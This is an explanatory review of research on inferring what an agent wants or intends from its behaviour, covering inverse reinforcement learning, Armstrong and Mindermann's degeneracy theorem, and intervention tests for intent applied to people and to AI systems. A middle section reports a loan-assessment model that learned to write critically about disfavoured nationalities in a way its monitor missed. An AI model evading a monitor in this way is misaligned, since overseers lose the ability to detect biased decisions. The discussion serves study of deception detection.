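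An observed policy is usually optimal under many reward functions. Suppose a mouse at a junction always goes to the chamber on the right. The right and left chambers might be worth 1 and 0 to it, or 100 and 0, or 5 and 4. Both might also be worth 0, since every policy is equally good for a mouse that wants nothing. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This method selects a reward function, but the mouse's behaviour doesn't show that its preference is that strong.

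### Watching the agent in many environments

Amin and Singh found that some of these ambiguities are harmless and that experiments can remove many of the others. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, makes no difference to an agent. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same wants as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as dollars and cents can represent the same price. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious because the agent's behaviour fits rewards that represent different wants.

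In their example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps the agent chooses a shortest path that passes through another square, y, because y is slightly rewarding too. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and this choice gives some idea of how much each square is worth to it.

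An experimenter who could create any environment at all would need surprisingly few of them. The procedure has two stages:

1. Put the states into pairs and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Pair off the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Change the odds until its choice switches.

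Suppose the mouse likes cheese best and an empty corner least, and give these the values 1 and 0. If the mouse prefers a nut to a gamble between cheese and the empty corner whenever the chance of cheese is below 0.3, and prefers the gamble whenever the chance is higher, the nut is worth 0.3. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

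Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could change a grid of 100 squares only by building walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an average error of more than 5 on the square whose value it estimated least accurately. Adding mazes chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible improved the estimates.

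An agent that wants nothing could behave in any way, so no number of mazes can rule it out. Amin and Singh set this case aside, which is reasonable if one already believes that the agent wants something. They also assume that the agent always chooses perfectly and wants the same things in every maze. Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

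### What unlimited data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what an observer could learn from unlimited data in one environment. Rewards in the paper can depend on the agent's state, its action and the next state.

If an agent always acts optimally, its policy shows only which actions are best in each state. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues consider agents that usually take better actions but sometimes take worse ones, and do so less often when the loss is larger. A mouse that chooses cheese over a nut 60% of the time, and cheese over chalk 95% of the time, shows roughly how much more it likes the nut than the chalk. This inference works only if the mouse's mistakes follow the pattern the observer assumes.

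Two changes to the reward function make no difference even to the policy of an agent like this. The first is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′. Over a whole journey the added terms cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so they never affect which route is best.

A mouse that only wants cheese may therefore behave exactly like one that also enjoys entering a tunnel on the way and dislikes leaving it just as much, after discounting. Changing the maze need not reveal the difference, because adding rewards in this way, known as potential shaping, preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor. For certain noisy agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by observing behaviour driven by the same wants under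 two different discount factors.

The second change matters when an action has uncertain results. Suppose pressing a lever gives the mouse cheese half the time and a nut half the time, and the mouse has no other way to get either. Its behaviour can show what pressing the lever is worth on average, say 5. But that average is the same whether cheese is worth 10 and a nut 0, or the reverse. If the lever is then altered to always give cheese, pressing it is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if enough of the environment changes, a reward function that fitted the old data perfectly may have almost any implications in the new one.

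This ambiguity matters a great deal for working out whether the mouse is after cheese or nuts, but not for copying the mouse in the original cage, where the same actions are best under both reward functions.

### Planners and rewards

So far the agent has either chosen perfectly or made mistakes of a known kind. People make many kinds of mistake, and observers do not know in advance which ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how well the agent chooses.

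Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the whole policy, and so can predict everything the agent will do and would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

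Their theorem has two parts:

- For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For any planner that can produce π at all, there is a reward function from which it produces π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The second part follows directly from what it means for a planner to be able to produce π. A complete record of what an agent would do therefore rules out no reward function.

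Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| What she wants | Value of tea and coffee to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 and 0 | She takes what she wants most. |
| Coffee | −1 and 0 | She takes what she wants least. |
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | She takes tea by rote. |

Watching her for longer would not settle what she wants. Suppose she pays extra for tea, walks to another café when the first has run out, and tells her friends how much she likes it. If she wants coffee but chooses perversely, paying extra for tea is another perverse choice. So is praising it, since she would choose her words perversely too. If she acts by rote, the walk and the conversation are part of the routine. Amin and Singh's method does not help here, because it depends on the agent choosing well, and a complete policy already specifies what she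 would do in every café an experimenter could build.

Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them and then try to provide it. Using an earlier result, they point out that whatever such a machine does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

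The perverse and rote accounts of the tea drinker look contrived, so one might hope to exclude them by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument that this does not help goes as follows:

1. Take any planner and reward function that fit the woman's policy. A program that produces both needs only one more short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, and it will produce the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any pair that fits it.
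2. A few more instructions turn the policy into the rote account. They set every reward to zero and define a planner that always produces this policy.
3. The rote account is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest account that fits.
4. To turn any account into its perverse opposite, one puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and has the planner reverse it. This adds very little to the length.

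The rote account can be as short as the ordinary one, even though an account with a goal can be much shorter than a list of choices, as it was for AlphaGo. The shortest program for the rote account could work out what a person who wanted tea would do, and then present the result as a routine. One could fairly object that a rote account that copies the ordinary one in this way is hardly a rival to it. But that objection is about how the program works, which its length does not measure.

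Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the ordinary account of a real person is probably more complex than its strange alternatives. Suppose the woman takes coffee whenever the menu lists it first. Most people would say she prefers tea but the order of the menu sways her. On another account, she wants coffee when it is listed first and tea when it is not, and always chooses perfectly. The second account needs only her policy and a rule that she wants whatever she does, while the first must also specify which of her choices are mistakes.

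Describing real biases takes a lot of detail of this kind. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of the effect for each person and each product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that the ordinary account contains information that is not in the policy. The argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. But they do not need it for the woman who always takes tea, because the three accounts of her are too close in simplicity for us to choose between them on that basis.

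The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the ordinary account is the single character "0" and all its rivals are very long. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short. Familiar programming languages seem to qualify, though nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

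Critics could respond to this dependence on language by arguing, in the spirit of Lewis's natural properties, that the right language is one in which ordinary human wants have short descriptions and perverse planners have long ones. The preference for simplicity would then favour the explanation that the person wants tea, but it would do so because the choice of language already assumed that people usually pursue what they want. That assumption would need its own support.

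Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we also count a program's running time, the rote account still does well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy alone. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the account in which the woman wants nothing, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other strange accounts to take its place. They complain that most such proposals come from a wish to avoid the result.

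### Evidence from inside the agent

The theorem is about what can be inferred from a policy. If there is a fact about what the woman wants, her brain may contain evidence of it that her policy does not.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite result, to lose the hand and so flatter Bob, and have judged from his confidence that he will win.

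Suppose Alice is a computer program. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In another, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Reading the program would show which end she has, provided that a label such as "chance of winning" means what it seems to mean. Brains have no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out what each state represents, which is hard even with a frog's brain. If Alice were human, an observer could also see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing a conclusion from this requires assumptions about how people choose.

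Internal evidence is probably most useful against the view that the tea drinker acts by rote. Someone who takes tea purely out of routine doesn't need to compare it with coffee. If researchers found a brain state that made this comparison, and her choice changed when they altered it, they would have good evidence that she was not acting by rote.

The perverse account is harder to test in this way. Suppose researchers found a quantity in her brain that was always higher for coffee, and she always took the drink for which it was lower. They could describe this as a desire for coffee combined with perverse choice, or as a dislike of coffee combined with sensible choice. The second description seems better, because a want is, at least in part, a state that tends to make a person pursue its object, and a state that makes her avoid coffee in all circumstances is not a want for coffee.

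This rules out someone who acts perversely in everything, but not a smoker who wants to stop and keeps lighting cigarettes, or someone who orders coffee only because it is at the top of the menu. Most disagreements about what people really want are about cases like these.

### Whether human nature justifies the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the theorem to David Hume's claim that one cannot infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is inexact, because what the woman wants is a fact about her, whether or not she ought to want it. But calling one of her choices a mistake applies a standard to it.

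People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Agreement alone does not show that those assumptions are true, because people born with the same false assumption would also agree.

Natural selection cannot show that animals want food rather than starvation, because it depends on what animals do. Animals that wanted food but chose perversely would have starved, but animals that wanted to starve and chose perversely would have eaten as well as those that wanted food and chose sensibly. If these last two kinds of animal really existed, selection could not favour the one that wanted food.

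A better justification starts from the observer's own case. A tea drinker usually knows that she drinks tea because she likes it, and she does not learn this by watching herself. Other tea drinkers have similar brains that developed in similar ways, so they probably drink it for the same kind of reason. This argument is consistent with the theorem because it uses evidence other than behaviour. It generalises from a single case, and people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if she were the only person who drank tea because she liked it.

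Shared human nature therefore justifies the general assumption that people mostly pursue what they want. It is less helpful for deciding whether the menu misled the woman or she wanted coffee that day, a kind of question on which people's judgements vary. The justification also weakens as the agent becomes less like the observer.

### Predicting conduct in new circumstances

An observer who knows what an agent wants, and knows that it chooses well, may still be unable to predict what it will do next without knowing its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much these unknown beliefs limit prediction. They assume that the agent does whatever its causal model of the world implies is best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

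Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. Two of the types naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. In the data, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

Now suppose that all the patients start taking another drug, which gives everyone that level of blood pressure. The data show how the treatments work for the two types who had it already, but not how they would work for the other three. Two causal models can agree on all the data and disagree about this:

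| Model | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| First model, with the new drug | 20% | 80% |
| Second model, with the new drug | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will stay with treatment 1, and an AI with the second will switch to treatment 0. Both want to cure patients, and their behaviour before the new drug arrived does not distinguish them. In Jay's case, the observer could not tell what he wanted because they did not know what he believed. Here the observer knows what the AI wants, but cannot predict its next action without knowing what it believes.

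Past behaviour can still narrow down the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in this example, the smallest advantage the AI could expect treatment 1 to have is

P₁(level, healthy) + P₀(level, ill) − 1

The first term, 0.4, is the proportion of all patients who naturally have that blood pressure and become healthy on treatment 1. The second, 0.2, is the proportion who naturally have it and stay ill on treatment 0. The result is therefore −0.4. Without any data it would have been −1, so the data help, but the AI might still expect treatment 1 to be worse. If far more patients had naturally had that blood pressure, and the proportions had been 0.8 and 0.7, the result would have been 0.5. The observer could then be sure that the AI would stay with treatment 1.

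Bellot and colleagues also show that observations in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the AI learns only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, and not how, an observer can rule out nothing from its past behaviour. Some of the AI's beliefs can't be identified from behaviour however much data there is, such as whether it expects that a patient would have done equally well in a different social group. Bellot and colleagues use this expectation to define whether the AI "intends" to be fair. That is an unusual definition of intending, since one can expect a decision to be fair without making it for that reason.

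In most of the results, the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. If the medical AI were really pursuing something that only tends to go with health, such as a good score on a blood test, the predictions would be less certain. If at least 90% of healthy patients also have a good score, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how health and the score are related, the minimum falls to −1, and past behaviour is no guide.

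### Animals and language models

Some agents' desires are easier to guess than others'. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. They argue that an observer can usually make a good guess at an animal's desires, because most of what animals do serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. The animal's actions then give some indication of its beliefs.

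They use the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. How it responds when its owner is obviously sceptical would be some evidence either way. But on both accounts, it is easy to see that the dog wants to go out and play.

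Smith and colleagues give several reasons why language models are harder to interpret:

- Nobody knows which basic drives, if any, they have. One could say that a model wants to reduce its errors in training, but that is like saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. It may describe what shaped the agent without describing anything the agent pursues.
- Their apparent beliefs change easily with the text they receive. A researcher who describes a new situation to a model may have changed what it believes, or may only have prompted it to play a part.
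- In a conversation, everything a model does is say things. A person who claims to believe one thing may act as though he believes another, but a model that only talks gives no such evidence.

The last difficulty is smaller for models that also act, such as those that write and run software, and Smith and colleagues suggest studying these models. The first difficulty is harder to avoid. The argument from shared human nature is weak here, because a model trained on human writing would produce humanlike statements about wants whether or not it had any. It also lacks the drives that all animals share.

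Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have chosen its words to deceive the monitor. It may also have acquired a habit of writing more critically about some nationalities, in which case deceiving the monitor was only an effect. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation would be needed to settle the question.

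## Testing for an intended effect by changing it

An observer who wants to know whether the loan-assessing model chose its words to deceive the monitor could remove the monitor and tell the model. If the model was hiding its use of nationality, it no longer has a reason to, but if it was only following a habit, it will probably write as before. The method is to leave the agent free to act, change one effect of its action, and see whether it still acts the same way.

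Compagno argues that an observer cannot tell which effect an agent intends just by watching, because the effects of an action occur together, as the water and the clicks do at every stroke of the pump. But if the observer oils the pump until it is silent and the man keeps pumping, that is good evidence that he was not pumping for the clicks.

### Blocking an effect

Compagno's main example is sport. Suppose that practising sport makes people lose weight, that losing weight makes them fit, and that being fit makes them live longer. Practising sport also wins them medals. An observer thinks people practise in order to be fit. Compagno describes three kinds of "confounding effect" that could make this a mistake:

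- A further effect comes after the supposed end. People may want to live longer, and want fitness only as a means to that.
- A mediating effect comes between the action and the supposed end. People may want only to lose weight, in which case fitness is a side effect.
- A parallel effect lies on a separate branch. People may want medals, and not care about their weight, their fitness or how long they live.

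The observer tests whether athletes practise for medals by forbidding some of them to enter competitions. If they practise as often as before, they were not practising for medals. To test for long life, Compagno suggests making people smoke. Weight loss needs a different approach, because in this model blocking it would also block fitness. The observer instead blocks fitness with a protein-free diet, on which people who practise still lose weight but do not get fit. If they carry on practising, they were not doing it for fitness or for anything that depends on fitness, and weight loss becomes a better candidate.

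These tests would be harder to run in practice, because they work only if the observer can change one effect without changing much else. Smoking shortens people's lives but also makes them less fit, and a diet without protein might leave athletes too tired to train, even if they still wanted to be fit.

An experimenter could randomly assign athletes to two groups, ban only one group from competing so that its members can't win medals, and compare how much the two groups practise. An ordinary causal experiment would instead change how much people practise and look for a difference in medals. Compagno denies that intentions are causes, but the test works equally well if they are.

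An observer can sometimes compare people who enter competitions with people who do not, instead of running an experiment. The comparison has to account for anything that affects both training and winning, such as age.

### Guaranteeing an effect

In another paper, Compagno quotes a passage in which Anscombe describes two ways of contradicting the intention of someone who does P to bring about Q. One can tell him that Q won't happen even if he does P, which corresponds to blocking Q, or that "it will happen whether you do P or not", which corresponds to guaranteeing Q. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a similar pair of conditions, in which an agent committed to a goal gives it up only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or can no longer achieve it.

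Sometimes the observer can rely on the weather to guarantee an effect. A fire, for example, gives both heat and light. In summer a room is warm whether or not anybody lights the fire, so if people leave it unlit then, they probably light fires for the heat. To check that they do not also want the light, the observer can compare how often people light fires in bright and dark rooms at the same temperature.

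Guaranteeing an effect can also reveal that an agent is aiming at it, even when the action cannot bring it about. Compagno says that if he performed magical rites to stay healthy, his intention would not be observable, because the rites would have no real effect. That seems too pessimistic. The man who pumps powdered chalk is not killing anyone, so we cannot test his intention by preventing deaths. But if he hears that somebody else has already shot the party chiefs, he will presumably stop pumping.

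In the simplest form of the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if the insurance money were going to arrive anyway, so he intended to collect the money, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The definition therefore covers what Bentham called direct intention and leaves out oblique intention.

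The test also allows for ends that an agent is unlikely to achieve. A surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. The surgeon did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would die without surgery would not make withholding surgery as good as operating. Guaranteeing that the patient would survive without surgery would make withholding it just as good, so if the patient had lived, the surgeon would have caused the survival intentionally.

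An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Suppose a man sets out to kill his uncle, but on the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Ward and colleagues deny that he killed his uncle intentionally. He did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, so as far as he knew, he gained nothing by hitting him. The definition therefore has to use the causal model that the agent believes, which may differ from the true one.

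### Acts with more than one end

An agent with two good reasons for an act may still do it when one of them is removed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He wants both of them dead. If Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, or were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and he would also plant it to kill Rufus alone. Testing one death at a time would therefore suggest that he intended neither.

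For example, suppose the man at the pump values his wages at 6, the chiefs' deaths at 6, and the effort of pumping at −5. If he does not pump, he gets neither the wages nor the deaths.

| What the observer does | Value of pumping | Value of not pumping | Advantage of pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Blocks the wages | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantees the wages | 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 | 6 | 1 |
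| Blocks both the wages and the deaths | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Guarantees both the wages and the deaths | 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 | 12 | −5 |

The figures for changing only the deaths are the same as those for changing only the wages. The man therefore keeps pumping if the observer changes only one effect, and stops only if the observer changes both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by considering sets of effects. An agent intends an effect if it belongs to some set where guaranteeing all the effects would make an alternative at least as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. The wages and the deaths together form such a set. Guaranteeing the clicks as well would also stop the man, but they are not needed to stop him, so they do not count as intended.

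Ward and colleagues adopt the same idea. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these alone would be enough for her to give. Giving also puts her on a newsletter's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 7. If one benefit is guaranteed either way, she still gives, because the other two are worth 8. If two are guaranteed, she keeps her money, because the third is worth only 4. Each pair of benefits is therefore a set of the required kind, so all three benefits are among her ends, while the newsletter is not.

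Blocking and guaranteeing always give the same answer in these two numerical examples, because the values of the effects add up. Let V be the total value of the effects, c the cost of the act, and B the value of the effects that the observer changes. If the observer blocks those effects, acting is worth V − B − c and not acting is worth 0. If the observer guarantees them, acting is worth V − c and not acting is worth B. The advantage of acting is V − B − c in both cases.

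Blocking an effect and guaranteeing it can give different test results when the effect's value depends on another effect. Suppose a switch by a hospital bed rings a bell and lights a lamp, and a patient presses it to attract a nurse, for which either signal is enough. Attracting the nurse is worth 12 to him, and the effort of reaching the switch subtracts 5. If the bell is already ringing, he won't press the switch, which shows that the bell matters to him. Blocking the bell doesn't show this, because he will still press the switch for the lamp.

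The reverse can happen when an agent needs both effects. Suppose a lever opens both locks on a safe, and a thief has no use for a safe with only one lock open. With the same numbers, she will not pull the lever if one lock is jammed shut, but she will pull it if one lock is already open. Here, blocking an effect reveals an end that guaranteeing it would miss, so an observer who can run both tests has reason to do so.

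Testing sets of effects becomes impractical as the number of effects grows. An action with ten effects has 1,023 possible sets to test. Compagno and Zennaro concede that trying every combination is not feasible for large problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hope that only a few outcomes will usually matter to an agent. This is plausible, but the observer has to guess which ones.

Even testing every set can miss an end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values each at 10 and studying at -1. She would still study for the grades if the job were guaranteed, but she would stop if the grades were guaranteed, since they would bring the job too. Because guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to stop her, the definition wrongly implies that she does not intend to get the job.

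Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the model by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give the student. Changing the accomplishment or the job alone would not stop her, but changing both as a set would, so the definition counts the job as intended. Ward and colleagues use the same rule about sets, so they need the same repair. An observer might not think to add the variable without already suspecting that the student valued the grades for two reasons. The choice of variables also determines how the definition handles the closeness problem, because it can distinguish hitting a man from killing him only if the model has a separate variable for each.

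### Inferring reasons from behaviour

Ward and colleagues disagree with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about which outcome an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from what the agent is trying to affect, and say that the agent intends the best result it considers possible. Suppose an app selects videos to keep a user watching. The best possible result for the app is that the user falls asleep with it still running, but it can't make this happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, the app intends this result and does not intend the ordinary watching it selected the videos to produce.

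Ward and colleagues correct this by asking what the agent intends in particular circumstances, and counting only outcomes that depend on its choice in those circumstances. In their example, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields. When the mines are in the east, he intends a submarine to go east. But if the signal fails to arrive and the submarine goes east anyway, he has not intentionally caused it to do so.

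This definition still refers to the agent's beliefs and wants, which an observer may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that refers only to behaviour. Let Γ be a rule that gives the agent's policy for every version of the environment, and let π be its policy in the actual environment M, so that Γ(M) = π. Now fix some outcomes Y at the values they have under π, and call the result M′. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if

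Γ(M′) ≠ Γ(M)

and no smaller set of changes would have altered its policy. The observer needs to know what the agent does in each environment, but not how much it values anything. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accordingly describes Ward and colleagues' account of intent as behavioural rather than mentalistic.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and wants if two conditions hold. The agent must choose an optimal policy in every version of the environment, and it must prefer π to an alternative only when π is strictly better. The proof runs in both directions:

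1. Suppose the agent switches from π to another policy when the observer guarantees Y. Guaranteeing Y makes no difference to the value of π, because Y already has the values that π gives it. Since the agent always chooses optimally, the other policy must now be at least as good as π. The agent therefore intended Y according to the definition based on beliefs and wants.
2. Suppose instead that guaranteeing Y would make another policy at least as good as π. If the other policy would be better, an optimal agent switches to it. If the two would be equally good, the agent still switches, because it follows π only for a strict gain.

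The theorem does not escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result about the tea drinker, because it assumes that the agent chooses well.

Compagno objects to any assumption of optimal choice because he thinks we should find out why people act before judging whether they acted rationally. That is a fair criticism of requiring perfect rationality, but his own test relies on a weaker assumption of the same kind. Unless people tend to stop doing things that no longer get them what they want, we can't infer from the fact that athletes stopped training that they wanted medals.

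Compagno and Zennaro also object to Ward and colleagues' decision to put agents inside a causal model, arguing that this obscures the difference between what a system does when left alone and what happens because an agent intervenes in it. They add that a variable for intention, with arrows running back from effects to actions, would create a causal loop. Ward and colleagues avoid the loop because their diagrams contain decisions and utilities but no arrows running backwards. Compagno and Zennaro instead propose two models, one of what would have happened without the agent and one of what did happen. They assume that the agent knows the true causal structure, which the man with the powdered chalk does not, and that conditions do not change much before the agent acts.

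The behavioural definition applies very widely. A thermostat turns off the boiler if a wood stove is already keeping the room warm, so by this definition it intends the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may attribute intent to any system that adapts. They consider it more appropriate the better the system fits the model of a rational agent. Compagno likewise leaves the observer to decide beforehand whether something counts as an action.

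The definition does exclude some systems whose output looks intentional. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a program that flips two coins to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and whether to say that it will admit this to the user. Sometimes it announces that it will make the trade and not admit it. Biasing the coins would make this announcement more common without making the program deceitful. The test also finds no intent to deceive, because the observer cannot change how the coins fall by changing the announcement's effects.

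### When the agent does not respond

An agent may carry on because it does not know anything has changed. If the party chiefs slip away from the house, the man at the pump will keep pumping until he hears about it. The observer therefore has to change what the agent believes as well as what will happen. In practice, changing the belief may be enough, for instance by convincing the man that the house is empty.

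Habit is harder to deal with. During a power cut, people reach for the light switch although they know it will not work. This does not show that they normally press it for some reason other than light. Devaluation experiments use this difference between habit and the pursuit of an end by making a reward unattractive and seeing whether an animal still works for it.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent can act with intent without planning. It considers artificial agents that learn from reward which actions to take but have no model for predicting the consequences. It uses the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants the result, believes the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. An artificial agent of this kind arguably meets the definition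 if training has made it favour actions that lead to the rewarded result, though the paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. If the agent does meet it, it could intend a result and still not change its behaviour when an observer guarantees that result, at least until further training changes its habits.

The same paper quotes a different test, in which an agent intends an effect if she would consider her action a failure without it. Bob would have considered the fire a failure if the insurer had refused to pay, but not if Alice's car had survived. This test doesn't require the agent to change course, so it works for people who act from habit. It is less useful to an observer who can't find out what the agent would count as failure.

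Ward and colleagues' example of an agent that does not respond comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on such levels. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, enough reason for the agent to go to the end. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change its route to collect them.

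It seems more likely that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level than that it wanted the coin and went right out of habit. It could still get through unfamiliar levels, so it was not just repeating a fixed series of moves. Ward and colleagues did not test every set of outcomes that included the coin, which they say would be infeasible, so the coin might still have been one reason among several.

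### When the agent responds for another reason

An agent may also change its behaviour when the observer alters an effect that the agent never wanted. Compagno's smokers would quit if cigarettes stopped giving them pleasure, but if cigarettes stopped damaging their lungs, they would carry on and might well smoke more. Suppose a woman values the pleasure of five cigarettes a day at 6 and the damage at -2, and the pleasure of twenty at 10 and the damage at -8. She smokes five, since that gives her a total of 4 rather than 2. If a new filter removes the damage, she will smoke twenty.

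She will also smoke twenty if she learns that her lungs will suffer the damage of five cigarettes a day however many she smokes, because twenty are then worth 8 to her and five are still worth 4. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition counts any change of policy, so it implies that she intended that amount of damage. This is right in the sense that she smokes five cigarettes *rather than twenty* in order to limit the damage, but she does not smoke five *rather than none* in order to damage her lungs.

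Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge intention by comparing an action with specified alternatives. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he takes it both for the money and to impress her. Compared with a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he takes it only to impress her. An observer should therefore specify the alternative. When the effect is changed, the observer should also record whether the agent gives up the action or does more of it.

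Behaviour can also depend on an effect when the agent did not choose the behaviour for that effect. If somebody had told the nervous nephew that his uncle was already dead, he would have stayed at home and would not have run anyone over. Davidson's climber, who lost his grip because the thought of letting go unnerved him, might have held on if he had known that the other man was certain to fall anyway. An observer who looked only for a change in behaviour would wrongly conclude that both men acted for those ends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner exclude the climber because he had no alternative at the moment he let go. This is reasonable, but the observer then has to know whether he had a choice, which the test does not show.

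The change may also affect what the agent wants or believes. Ward and colleagues met this problem in 2024 when they demonstrated their method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model since superseded, so their results are not evidence about current models. In one demonstration, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

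In another demonstration, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. The apple control shows that GPT-4 was not just responding to any mention of fruit. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later used the same definition to build benchmarks that test whether language models have consistent intentions.

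The method gave a much less clear result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate some dangerous instructions from French into English. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user repeated the request and added that they already knew how to do what the instructions described. The added sentence was meant to guarantee that the user would have the knowledge either way. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour in response, the behavioural definition, taken literally, implies that it had translated the instructions *in order to* give the user dangerous knowledge.

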